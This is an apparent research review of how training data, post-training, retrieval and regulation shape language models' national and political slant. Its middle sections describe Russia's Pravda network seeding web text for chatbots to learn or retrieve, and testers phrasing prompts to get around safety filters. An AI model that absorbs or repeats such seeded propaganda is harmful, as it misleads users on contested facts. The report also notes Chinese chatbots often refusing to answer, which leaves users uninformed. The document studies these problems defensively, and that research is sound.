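These figures are the shares of marked answers on the ten most sensitive topics. CEIAS attributes the pattern to China's approval process, which requires a model to refuse or stay within official limits on at least 90% of a 2,000-question test. That would give a lab a reason to train safe stock phrases into a model. But those phrases are also common in the Chinese text used for pretraining, and the large effect of Mandarin in three models is consistent with either source. The results may also depend on who was running the model, since CEIAS reached all four models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, and some hosts may add their own instructions.

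Query language changed GLM-5's answers a lot and Qwen 3.5's hardly at all, although both models come from Chinese labs that face the same rules and can collect much the same Chinese web text. Each lab's own choices therefore seem to matter a great deal.

### One model adapted for Ukrainian and Russian speakers

Comparing models built on the same foundation removes many of the differences between labs. Kamińska and Klynina tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three versions of it that other developers had trained further. Lapa is for Ukrainian speakers, and so is MamayLM, which comes from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Saiga is for Russian speakers.

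The researchers chose ten disputed claims, such as whether Ukraine's government is a "Nazi regime" and whether Ukrainians are a separate nation. For each one, the model had to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian state's version. A detailed prompt told it to act as a neutral historian and rank the arguments before giving a figure. With this prompt in Russian, the average shares for the documented position were:

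| Model | Intended speakers | Documented position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa resisted the Russian claims least and Saiga most. On six of the ten claims, Lapa gave the larger share to the Russian version. It was below the four-model average in every language, by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. But MamayLM, which is also meant for Ukrainians, scored 27 points above Lapa and within half a point of Saiga.

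The largest gap was on the "Nazi regime" claim, where Lapa gave the documented position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed mostly the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a legitimate side of a historical debate. The extra training seems to have changed how the model judged the arguments more than which facts it could produce.

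Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa learned mostly from Ukrainian literature and everyday writing, while Saiga learned from Russian political journalism that included rebuttals of state propaganda. They did not examine either model's training text, so this is a conjecture. They also suggest that Lapa had little extra training in Russian and relied on what Gemma had learned in that language. This doesn't explain why Lapa scored lower than Gemma.

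Gemma's influence is still visible in the adapted models. Asked in Russian about the annexation of Crimea, all four assigned exactly 75% to the documented position, and two wrote identical answers. The researchers think the many international legal documents on Crimea had more effect than any later training.

The percentages are not very reliable. Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that position 35%. When asked the same question in Russian with a shorter, conversational prompt, it gave 75%. With ten claims and a model this sensitive to format, the 27-point difference between Lapa and MamayLM is more reliable than the half-point difference between MamayLM and Saiga.

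The study also can't settle the dispute over training stages. The version of Gemma 3 it tested could follow detailed instructions, so it had probably been through post-training. Developers who adapt a model may train it further on plain text, example conversations or both, and the scores don't show which changed the stance.

### How both stages can contribute

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure different things. Waight and colleagues compare one model's answers in two languages, while Bladon and Bent compare one model at two stages of training. A simple addition to the earlier toy model shows why both can be right:

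stance in a language = stance after pretraining + change from post-training

In the earlier example, the model's stance on China's government after pretraining was +0.20 in Chinese and −0.25 in English. The table adds invented changes from post-training.

| Change from post-training | Chinese | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| +0.40 in both languages | +0.60 | +0.15 | 0.45 |
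| −0.30 in both languages | −0.10 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| +0.40 in English only | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0.05 |

If post-training shifts the model's answers by the same amount in every language, it can change which side the model takes without changing the gap between languages. A study that compares only languages would miss this shift. A study that compares the model before and after post-training, but only in English, would find a large effect and miss the gap between languages left by pretraining.

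Bladon and Bent's results are compatible with this account. On average, post-training increased the effect of asking in Chinese by only 0.20, which is indistinguishable from no change. But it increased the effect by about 2 in Mistral and reduced it by about 1 in Qwen, so real post-training doesn't always move every language equally.

The type of question matters too. Text about China's parliament, which Waight and colleagues asked about, can directly teach a model how to describe that parliament. It is much less useful for answering Bladon and Bent's short scenario about an unnamed aircraft and two interchangeable countries. Pretraining could therefore have a large effect on answers to the questions in the *Nature* paper and almost none on answers to Bladon and Bent's.

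Other evidence suggests that post-training often builds on the slant a model acquired in pretraining. The effect of scripted news reported by Waight and colleagues survived a short round of mostly English post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stances had the same direction before and after post-training but differed in strength. Neither result rules out that a lab could deliberately reverse the slant.

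Pretraining can also affect post-training indirectly. Many labs use a reward model, a language model that scores possible answers so that the assistant learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences between the values rewarded by models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data. A slant that first appears during post-training may therefore come from the text used to pretrain the reward model. The example conversations used in post-training are also data, which is another reason Bladon and Bent's contrast between "humans" and "data" is too sharp.

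### An experiment to separate the stages

The most direct test would swap post-training between models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two open base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of example instructions. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

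Across 32 biases, models with the same base model resembled each other more than models trained on the same instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well models cluster, grouping them by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028. Both groupings are loose, but the result recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

National slant may behave differently from cognitive biases, because a lab may write examples about Taiwan specifically to control the answer. Nobody wrote those instructions to make a model more or less prone to cognitive biases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, and the experiment didn't include training on feedback.

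A version for foreign affairs would start with two base models of the same design, pretrained from scratch on corpora that differ only in how much of one country's state media they contain. Each would then go through two kinds of post-training, for example with feedback from people in China and from people in the United States. Suppose the four models' answers about China's government had these invented scores:

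| Pretraining corpus | Chinese feedback | American feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With state media | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Without state media | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Here state media in the corpus adds 0.4 whichever group gives the feedback, and Chinese feedback adds 0.3 whichever corpus the model learned from. If state media mattered only in the models with Chinese feedback, the two stages would be interacting, and it would make no sense to assign a fixed share of the slant to each. To find out which stage creates the differences between languages, the researchers would need to repeat the test in several languages and either use the same reward model throughout or vary it separately.

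Researchers could measure slant in a base model by giving it the opening of a news report about a border incident, letting it write the rest, and having people judge which country the article favours. Repeating the test on the intermediate versions that some open developers publish would also show when a slant appears.

Researchers could already run a smaller test by giving the base versions of Qwen and Llama the same openly available post-training, since Alibaba's post-training data isn't public. If Qwen stayed neutral, Alibaba's post-training would be the likely source of its preference for China. If Qwen became pro-China and Llama didn't, Qwen must have acquired a preference in pretraining that the choice between A and B didn't reveal.

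## What changes when the model searches the web?

A chatbot that searches the web draws on both its training corpus and the pages it has just fetched. Fetching those pages is called retrieval. A search system typically turns the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model receives those documents with the question and writes its answer.

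When a model searches the web, it also draws on the pages it retrieves, which have their own mix of languages, countries and outlets. These pages can include this morning's news, which no training corpus does. They can also vary between users, because search engines adjust their results to the user's location. Publishers' restrictions affect which pages the model can retrieve. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that a chatbot provider that respects the BBC's restrictions may find BBC reports harder to retrieve than pages with less legal protection.

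Researchers can compare many retrieval mixtures with little compute because they only have to give the same model different documents, whereas testing a new training mixture means training a model again.

### Territorial disputes answered from chosen sources

In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) added retrieval to the BorderLines questions about who owns disputed territories by giving the model ten Wikipedia passages with each question. In one version, all the passages were in the language of the question. In another, they could be in English or any claimant's language.

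Without retrieval, Command-R had a bias score of 28.7%, because it named the controlling country more often when asked in that country's language. Retrieving passages in the language of the question cut the score to 12.2%, and retrieving passages in all the relevant languages cut it to 5.9%. Agreement between Command-R's answers across languages rose from 64.2% to 74.3% and 78.7%, respectively. GPT-4o was already more consistent without retrieval, and passages in the question's language alone slightly reduced its consistency, from 79.9% to 77.2%.

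When the researchers gave the models passages only in a different language from the question, the bias changed direction. So the passages could outweigh what the models had learned in training to associate with the question's language, but they didn't always. GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, with questions in several languages. It answered that the islands belonged to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in simplified Chinese. Both times, it used the passage to justify its answer.

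Adding languages to the collection also doesn't guarantee that passages in those languages reach the model. When the question was in English, about 94% of the passages the system retrieved from the multilingual collection were also in English.

Wikipedia is an easy case, since its editions share a neutrality policy and the answer key for these questions also came from Wikipedia. In a later study, Li and colleagues replaced it with their collection of state media articles. In one condition, the model received only articles from the country whose language matched the question's, so a question about Crimea in Russian came with Russian state media. In the other, it received articles pooled from the state media of all the claimants. They ran both conditions with the outlets' English-language articles, which mostly address foreigners, and again with articles in the outlets' domestic languages.

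For all four models tested, pooling sources made answers more consistent across languages and less biased than relying on one country's outlets. The largest bias came from a single country's English-language articles, which raised the bias score above 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. A score of 100% means that a model names the controlling country twice as often in that country's language as in the other claimants' languages, for instance 80% of the time against 40%.

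Oddly, a state's English articles shift answers to questions in Arabic or Spanish more than its Arabic or Spanish articles do. Li and colleagues suggest that articles for foreigners may be more polarising, or that models may adopt a slant more readily when they read it in English, but they didn't separate the two explanations. One way to do so would be to translate the domestic articles into English before giving them to the model. If the bias then rose to the level seen with the articles for foreigners, the language of the documents would be the main cause.

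However, pooling also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia about who controls each territory, measured only on the English answers. State media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia passages raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues call this a loss of factuality, which may be a little harsh, because the questions ask whom a territory belongs to, and a pool of state media includes the arguments of governments that claim a place without governing it. Still, an answer that is wrong in every language doesn't help a user who wants to know who governs an island.

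The four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) all date from 2024. The researchers kept them to allow comparison with the Wikipedia study and left newer models to later work. Better instructions might reduce the problem even in old models. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) describes a method that makes a model weigh conflicting documents before it answers. On the same territorial questions, the method raised GPT-4o's two agreement scores by 15% and 19.6% over plain retrieval.

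### Known falsehoods put to commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots search a collection far larger than state media alone, and they do fairly well against false stories in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each story, and asked six chatbots with web access all 30.

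The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots corrected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Meta AI failed the debunking standard on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

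NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even so, search engines failed more often than chatbots, though one of the four was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

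The chatbots probably did well largely because fact-checkers had already covered the stories. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chat assistants rely heavily on fact-checking sites. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the NPR test, and other organisations may have covered some of them too. A chatbot may do worse on a false story that is too new to have been fact-checked.

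### False claims and slanted wording

All of NPR's questions were in English. Lin and Blachez (July 2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, reported a NewsGuard test of eleven chatbots in English and Mandarin. They used ten false claims that favour Beijing (five about Taiwan and five about the West) and again asked a neutral and a leading question about each, which gave 220 answers in each language. They also counted answers that contained stock phrases of Chinese propaganda.

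| Share of answers | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a false claim (all) | 24% | 33% |
| Repeated a false claim about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Repeated a false claim about the West | 15% | 25% |
| Contained a stock propaganda phrase | 7% | 18% |

The 33% doesn't quite fit the figures below it, since 38% and 25% average to about 32%. Using the published 33%, a nine-point gap would arise by chance about one time in 25 if all the answers were independent, but they aren't, because they concern only ten claims. The subject made a bigger difference than the language, and the gap between Taiwan and the West was 15 points with both languages combined.

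Results for single chatbots are weaker still, because each gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, at 10% in English (two answers) and 25% in Mandarin (five). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. Some of the versions NewsGuard lists, such as Gemini 2.0, were also old by July 2026.

The sources a model retrieves can make its answers differ by language. For example, when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

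The count of propaganda phrases measures political slant rather than factual accuracy. Researchers can mark a claim about a petition as true or false, but "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" is a political position, which a fact-checker can't refute in the same way. When NewsGuard asked Pi in Mandarin to write a post about a false story, Pi's reply left out the story and used that phrase instead. The reply would pass a test for false claims because it repeated none, even though it took Beijing's side completely.

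Suppose country A shoots down country B's aircraft and then spreads a false report that the crew had fired first. A chatbot could reject the report and still describe the aircraft as an "intruder" throughout. It would pass NPR's test, but might be rated as slanted towards A in the comparisons of favourability by Waight and colleagues. Passing a test for false claims is therefore no evidence that a chatbot's wording is neutral. In NewsGuard's figures, the slanted phrases were more than twice as common in Mandarin as in English, while false claims were only about 1.4 times as common. Slanted wording may depend more on language than false claims do, perhaps because fact-checkers rarely write about wording.

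Refusals complicate the scores further. Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-Beijing claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The audit counts these refusals as failures, although they leave the user uninformed rather than spread the claim.

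### Were some sites written for chatbots?

Some researchers believe that Russia publishes websites mainly for language models to learn from or find, a practice they call "LLM grooming". The usual example is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to The Decoder, the French agency Viginum traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

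In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (March 2025), Sadeghi and Blachez estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They found that ten chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of answers. As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

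Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer a different explanation, which is that some topics are data voids, with so few reliable sources that a search returns whatever there is. They asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, putting each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only 4 cited one in support of a false claim. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were to narrow questions, such as ones about particular biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None were to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

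Alyukov and colleagues also criticise the 33% figure, saying that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, wrote obscure ones to get around safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. The objections are serious, but their own 5% figure depends just as much on the choice of 13 questions. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would come across a false claim.

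Later evidence suggests that the Pravda sites are a small part of what chatbots cite. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view, while the rates differed little between languages. The study didn't test questions in Russian, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern would hold there.

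Deliberate seeding and data voids are compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network built to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material on every topic. This breadth is weak evidence about intent, because a publisher that can translate millions of articles cheaply will fill many voids without targeting them. Lawfare argues that some chatbot failures are by-products of stories spread for human readers, while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, maintains that the network aimed to reach the models themselves.

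Most of this evidence concerns retrieval. A provider can remove a site from its search results at once, but removing the site's influence from a trained model is harder. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl's archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It couldn't test this because the training data for the base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

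Its tests with older material had mixed results. The model completed an article by the Russian state outlet RT about American laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian influence site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A network of pro-Chinese sites mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive contains empty pages.

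Researchers could test how the two explanations combine by using retrieval, as Li and colleagues did. They could ask one model the same narrow questions with four collections of documents, containing the Pravda pages, a reliable article on the topic, both, or neither. If one reliable article stopped the false answers, the void in reliable coverage would be the main weakness, and publishing such articles would help. If the false answers continued because dozens of Pravda pages outnumbered the article, the volume of seeded text would matter in itself. The experiment couldn't show what the network's owners intended.

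## How do developers and governments set the mixture now?

Developers choose how much text from each language and kind of source goes into pretraining. Most published methods for choosing are designed to raise test scores or reduce prediction errors. They use a text's language, subject and quality, but not its country or who controls its publisher. China has a rule on combining foreign and domestic text, but the rule sets no ratio. The European Union requires developers to describe their training data but lets them keep the exact mixture secret.

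### Dividing a corpus among languages

The simplest rule is to keep natural shares, so that each language gets the share it has in the collected text. A few large languages then take up most of the training. Temperature sampling reduces this imbalance by raising each language's volume of text to a power α (alpha) between 0 and 1:

share of a language = (its volume)^α ÷ (sum of every language's volume^α)

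*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the same formula with 1/τ in place of α, where τ is the "temperature", and measures volume in words. Languages have their natural shares at α = 1 and equal shares at α = 0.

Suppose three languages have 900, 90 and 10 units of text. At α = 1 their shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. At α = 0.3, raising each volume to the power α gives 7.70, 3.86 and 2.00, so the shares are about 57%, 28% and 15%.

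Suppose that state outlets supply 17.8% of the text in the smallest language, the share that Li and colleagues found for Uyghur. Increasing that language from 1% to 14.7% of the corpus then increases those outlets' share of the whole corpus from about 0.2% to 2.6%. The developer only wanted the model to learn a small language better, but has also made one or more governments' writing about 15 times as common in the training data.

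The extra text has to come from repetition. If the model trains on 1,000 units, the smallest language must fill 147 of them with only 10 units of text, so the model sees each page about 15 times. UniMax, a 2023 method listed in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), caps how many times any language's text is repeated and makes the shares as equal as possible within that limit. With a cap of four passes, the smallest language gets 40 units, the middle one 360 and the largest the remaining 600.

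| Rule | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language | State outlets' share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares (α = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Temperature sampling (α = 0.3) | 57% | 28% | 15% | 2.6% |
| Near-equal shares, at most four passes | 60% | 36% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Equal shares (α = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.9% |

The last column assumes that state outlets publish nothing in the other two languages.

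Real corpora are much more uneven than this. FineWeb-2 has about 4,200 Russian pages for every Uyghur one. At α = 0.3, a model would train on about 12 Russian pages for every Uyghur one, which would mean repeating the Uyghur pages many times.

Which governments benefit depends on the language. State media supply 6.8% of the Māori pages in FineWeb-2 and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic ones, all from outlets that Li and colleagues count as independent. They also supply 7.0% of the Latin-script Serbian pages, but 95.5% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. Temperature sampling gives extra weight to all three languages, whether their state media are independent or controlled.

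Giving a small language extra weight doesn't change the state outlets' share of the text in that language, which is 17.8% for the smallest language at any α. In the earlier toy model, the language's average stance would therefore stay the same, and the extra weight would act through the pool of text that all languages share. Repetition could also make the model memorise more official phrases, but a model that learns a small language better may give fewer bland or mistaken answers in it.

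### Mixtures chosen to reduce prediction error

Researchers can also estimate the best mixture instead of choosing α by hand. They train small models on several mixtures and measure how badly each model predicts a set of test documents. Then they fit a formula, called a scaling law, that relates the error to the mixture and to the size of the model and its training data. They train the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted error.

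Recent work has refined these formulas for multilingual models. *ATLAS* (2025) accounts for how much training on one language helps or hurts performance in each of the others. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) is named after the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among members of a team, in this case the languages. The paper compares its mixtures with equal shares, smoothed shares and two other methods.

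*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) examines how to train models on scarce text, such as text in a small language. Repeating the scarce text brought diminishing returns, but models tolerated far more repetition when it was mixed with plenty of general text than when they trained on it alone. Larger models also learned more from the same limited supply. The paper gives a formula for the mixing ratio that produces the best performance on the scarce kind of text, given the amount available and the computing budget. This could help speakers of small languages, but a developer who follows the formula may repeat a state news agency's articles many times.

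Under all these methods, a page is useful if it helps the model predict the test documents, whoever wrote the page. The choice of test documents therefore matters a great deal. If nine in ten test reports about the aircraft that country A shot down near its border with B come from A's newspapers, the best-scoring mixture will teach the model A's wording. With equal numbers of reports from A and B, the same method would favour a mixture that predicts both well. Developers could therefore use these methods to balance sources if they first decided what balance they wanted.

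### The documented mixtures of Apertus and OLMo 3

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, has one of the best-documented mixtures. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a first version trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. They gave about 40% of the pretraining data to languages other than English, far more than most developers do. They kept those languages at their "natural frequency" in FineWeb-2 and did not use temperature sampling to increase the share of the smallest ones.

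Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining these models in *Apertus 1.5* and published the share of each text source. The third of the four stages, which they call the cooldown, uses more carefully selected data than the first two.

| Text source | Earlier stages | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Educational English web pages (DCLM-Edu) | 47.5% | 20.5% |
| Web pages in other languages (FineWeb2-HQ+) | 20.1% | 14.4% |
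| Multilingual PDF documents | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Translations | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| Other sources | 6.2% | 14.3% |

To choose new sources, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on English web text and replaced 30% of its cooldown data with the candidate source. They added a source only if it was public, had an acceptable licence and improved the model's test results. A newspaper archive from an under-represented country would probably not qualify if it taught the model a new account of a border dispute but no new facts covered by the tests.

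For web pages in other languages, a quality classifier picks the best 10% of documents in each of the 100 languages with the most text. The remaining languages each contribute a random 10%. Because every language keeps the same fraction, their relative shares stay roughly the same as before filtering. The mix of outlets within a language may still change, because the classifier, like simpler quality filters, may favour news agency reports over forum posts.

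Honoring publishers' opt-outs may have a larger effect. For the first version of Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed all of those sites' pages, including pages that Common Crawl had collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. For Apertus 1.5, the developers also apply opt-outs retroactively and use no paywalled sources.

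If developers apply later opt-outs to older crawls, a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 also disappears from the 2014 data. Developers who ignore later opt-outs can still use its 2014 pages. State-controlled outlets have less reason to block crawlers, so a rule that protects publishers' rights could raise those outlets' share of the news. The datasets and filtering tools are public, so researchers could measure the effect by counting state media pages before and after filtering.

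OLMo 3's training data is also public, and it is mostly English. Ceron and colleagues sampled it to measure its political balance. They classified 3.84% of the documents in the main pretraining data as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. In the example dialogues used for post-training, the ratio was 6.28 to 1. These ratios don't measure whether the data contains more of A's or B's account of the aircraft, since left-wing and right-wing newspapers in A may agree that the pilot was an intruder.

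None of the selection rules in the two Apertus reports mentions a page's country or the government behind it. Commercial developers reveal too little about their mixtures for outsiders to know whether they balance sources on foreign affairs.

### National models and their viewpoint

Apertus is a national project led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its makers present it as an alternative to dependence on a few companies, not as a Swiss view of world events, and specifically Swiss text plays a small part in its training. The first version's developers listed possible Swiss sources but left them out of pretraining. In Apertus 1.5, Swiss court decisions make up 2.7% of the cooldown text.

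The Swiss viewpoint enters mainly in post-training, through the Swiss AI Charter, an eleven-article document that draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality and consensus-building. Under the charter, the model should acknowledge several world views, avoid "taking sides too soon", distinguish the defence of fundamental rights from contested partisan positions, and put factual correctness above style. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. People agree more easily on a principle like neutrality than on how to apply it. Two people who both want a neutral model may disagree about whether it should call the aircraft an "intruder".

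For the first version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, use the charter to rate possible answers to controversial questions on a scale of 1 to 9. Apertus then learned to prefer the higher-rated answers. Bladon and Bent found a strong preference for China in the post-trained version of an earlier Qwen model, so the rater's own slant could have affected Apertus's answers about China. Having a second model from another country rate the same answers would show how much the choice of rater matters.

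In Taiwan, worries about models' viewpoints are more direct. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national academy, withdrew an experimental model within days of its release because it answered some questions as if Taiwan were part of the People's Republic, for example by naming Xi Jinping as the country's leader. Its developer had trained it partly on instruction data converted from simplified to traditional Chinese characters, which left the content unchanged. Taiwan's government has also funded a model called TAIDE, partly to reduce reliance on models shaped by mainland Chinese text.

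### China's rules on sources

China regulates what goes into training corpora. The main text is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the registration process for public chatbots, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. In a note to the English translation, the Georgetown University research centre CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

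Three of its rules affect the national makeup of a corpus:

- Each language must have several sources of training data.
- A developer who needs foreign data must see that foreign and domestic data are "reasonably combined".
- A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information.

The rule on foreign data goes back at least to a February 2024 document, which ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. Neither that document nor the 2025 standard gives a ratio. Under the 2025 standard's suggested test, an assessor checks that the records show either no foreign data or a reasonable proportion of domestic to foreign data. A wholly domestic corpus therefore passes, while a wholly foreign one presumably fails. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes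 text from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. The rule doesn't require a balance within each language, so a developer with a lot of American text in English could apparently comply by adding mainland text in Chinese.

The requirement for several sources doesn't guarantee several viewpoints either. The standard counts each domain name as one source, so two websites that print the same government script count as two. Since state-coordinated text is spread thinly over very many sites, a corpus could have thousands of sources and still repeat one account. The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), the draft of a companion standard, contains a similar rule, which assessors would check by counting the sources.

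The 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy information probably narrows the range of views most. The categories include inciting separatism, undermining national unity and "harming the national image". Suppose a Taiwanese newspaper has 1,000 articles online and an assessor objects to 60 of them, or 6%. The developer must leave out the whole site, including the 940 articles that nobody objected to. If the assessor objects to only 40, the developer can keep the site but must still filter out articles like those before training. A manual check of at least 4,000 items from the finished data must find at least 96% acceptable.

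These rules could produce a slant without any instruction to praise the government. They exclude every article from a newspaper that often criticises China, including its reports on other countries, but are unlikely to exclude any from a state news agency.

### The EU's public summaries

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers pretraining and post-training but not documents that a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question.

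Providers must describe the languages in the data, with a focus on the EU's official languages. They need to mention national or regional characteristics only where this information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times its bottom. The notice says explicitly that providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

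The most useful part for studying news sources is a list of websites. A provider that runs its own crawlers must name the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A researcher could check whether a large provider's list includes Xinhua or the BBC, but could not tell from the list alone how many pages either one supplied.

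The list also leaves out sites whose pages the provider obtained through a public dataset. For large public datasets, such as a Common Crawl archive, the provider gives the dataset's name and a link. Outsiders can then examine the original archive, but they may not know which pages the provider kept after filtering. Even a complete list of domains would not reveal state-coordinated text on sites with no known link to a government.

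The Commission says the summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and to protect linguistic and cultural diversity. However, the template's main purpose is to help people enforce their legal rights, especially copyright. A copyright holder mainly needs to know whether a developer used a newspaper, while a researcher studying slant also needs to know how much of each newspaper the developer used and on which subjects.

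The obligation to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent amendment postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left these powers in place.

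Around that date, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were on separate pages that the researchers found almost by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, but many are vague or incomplete, and the AI Office is reportedly investigating whether providers have complied.

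## Is any mixture of sources principled?

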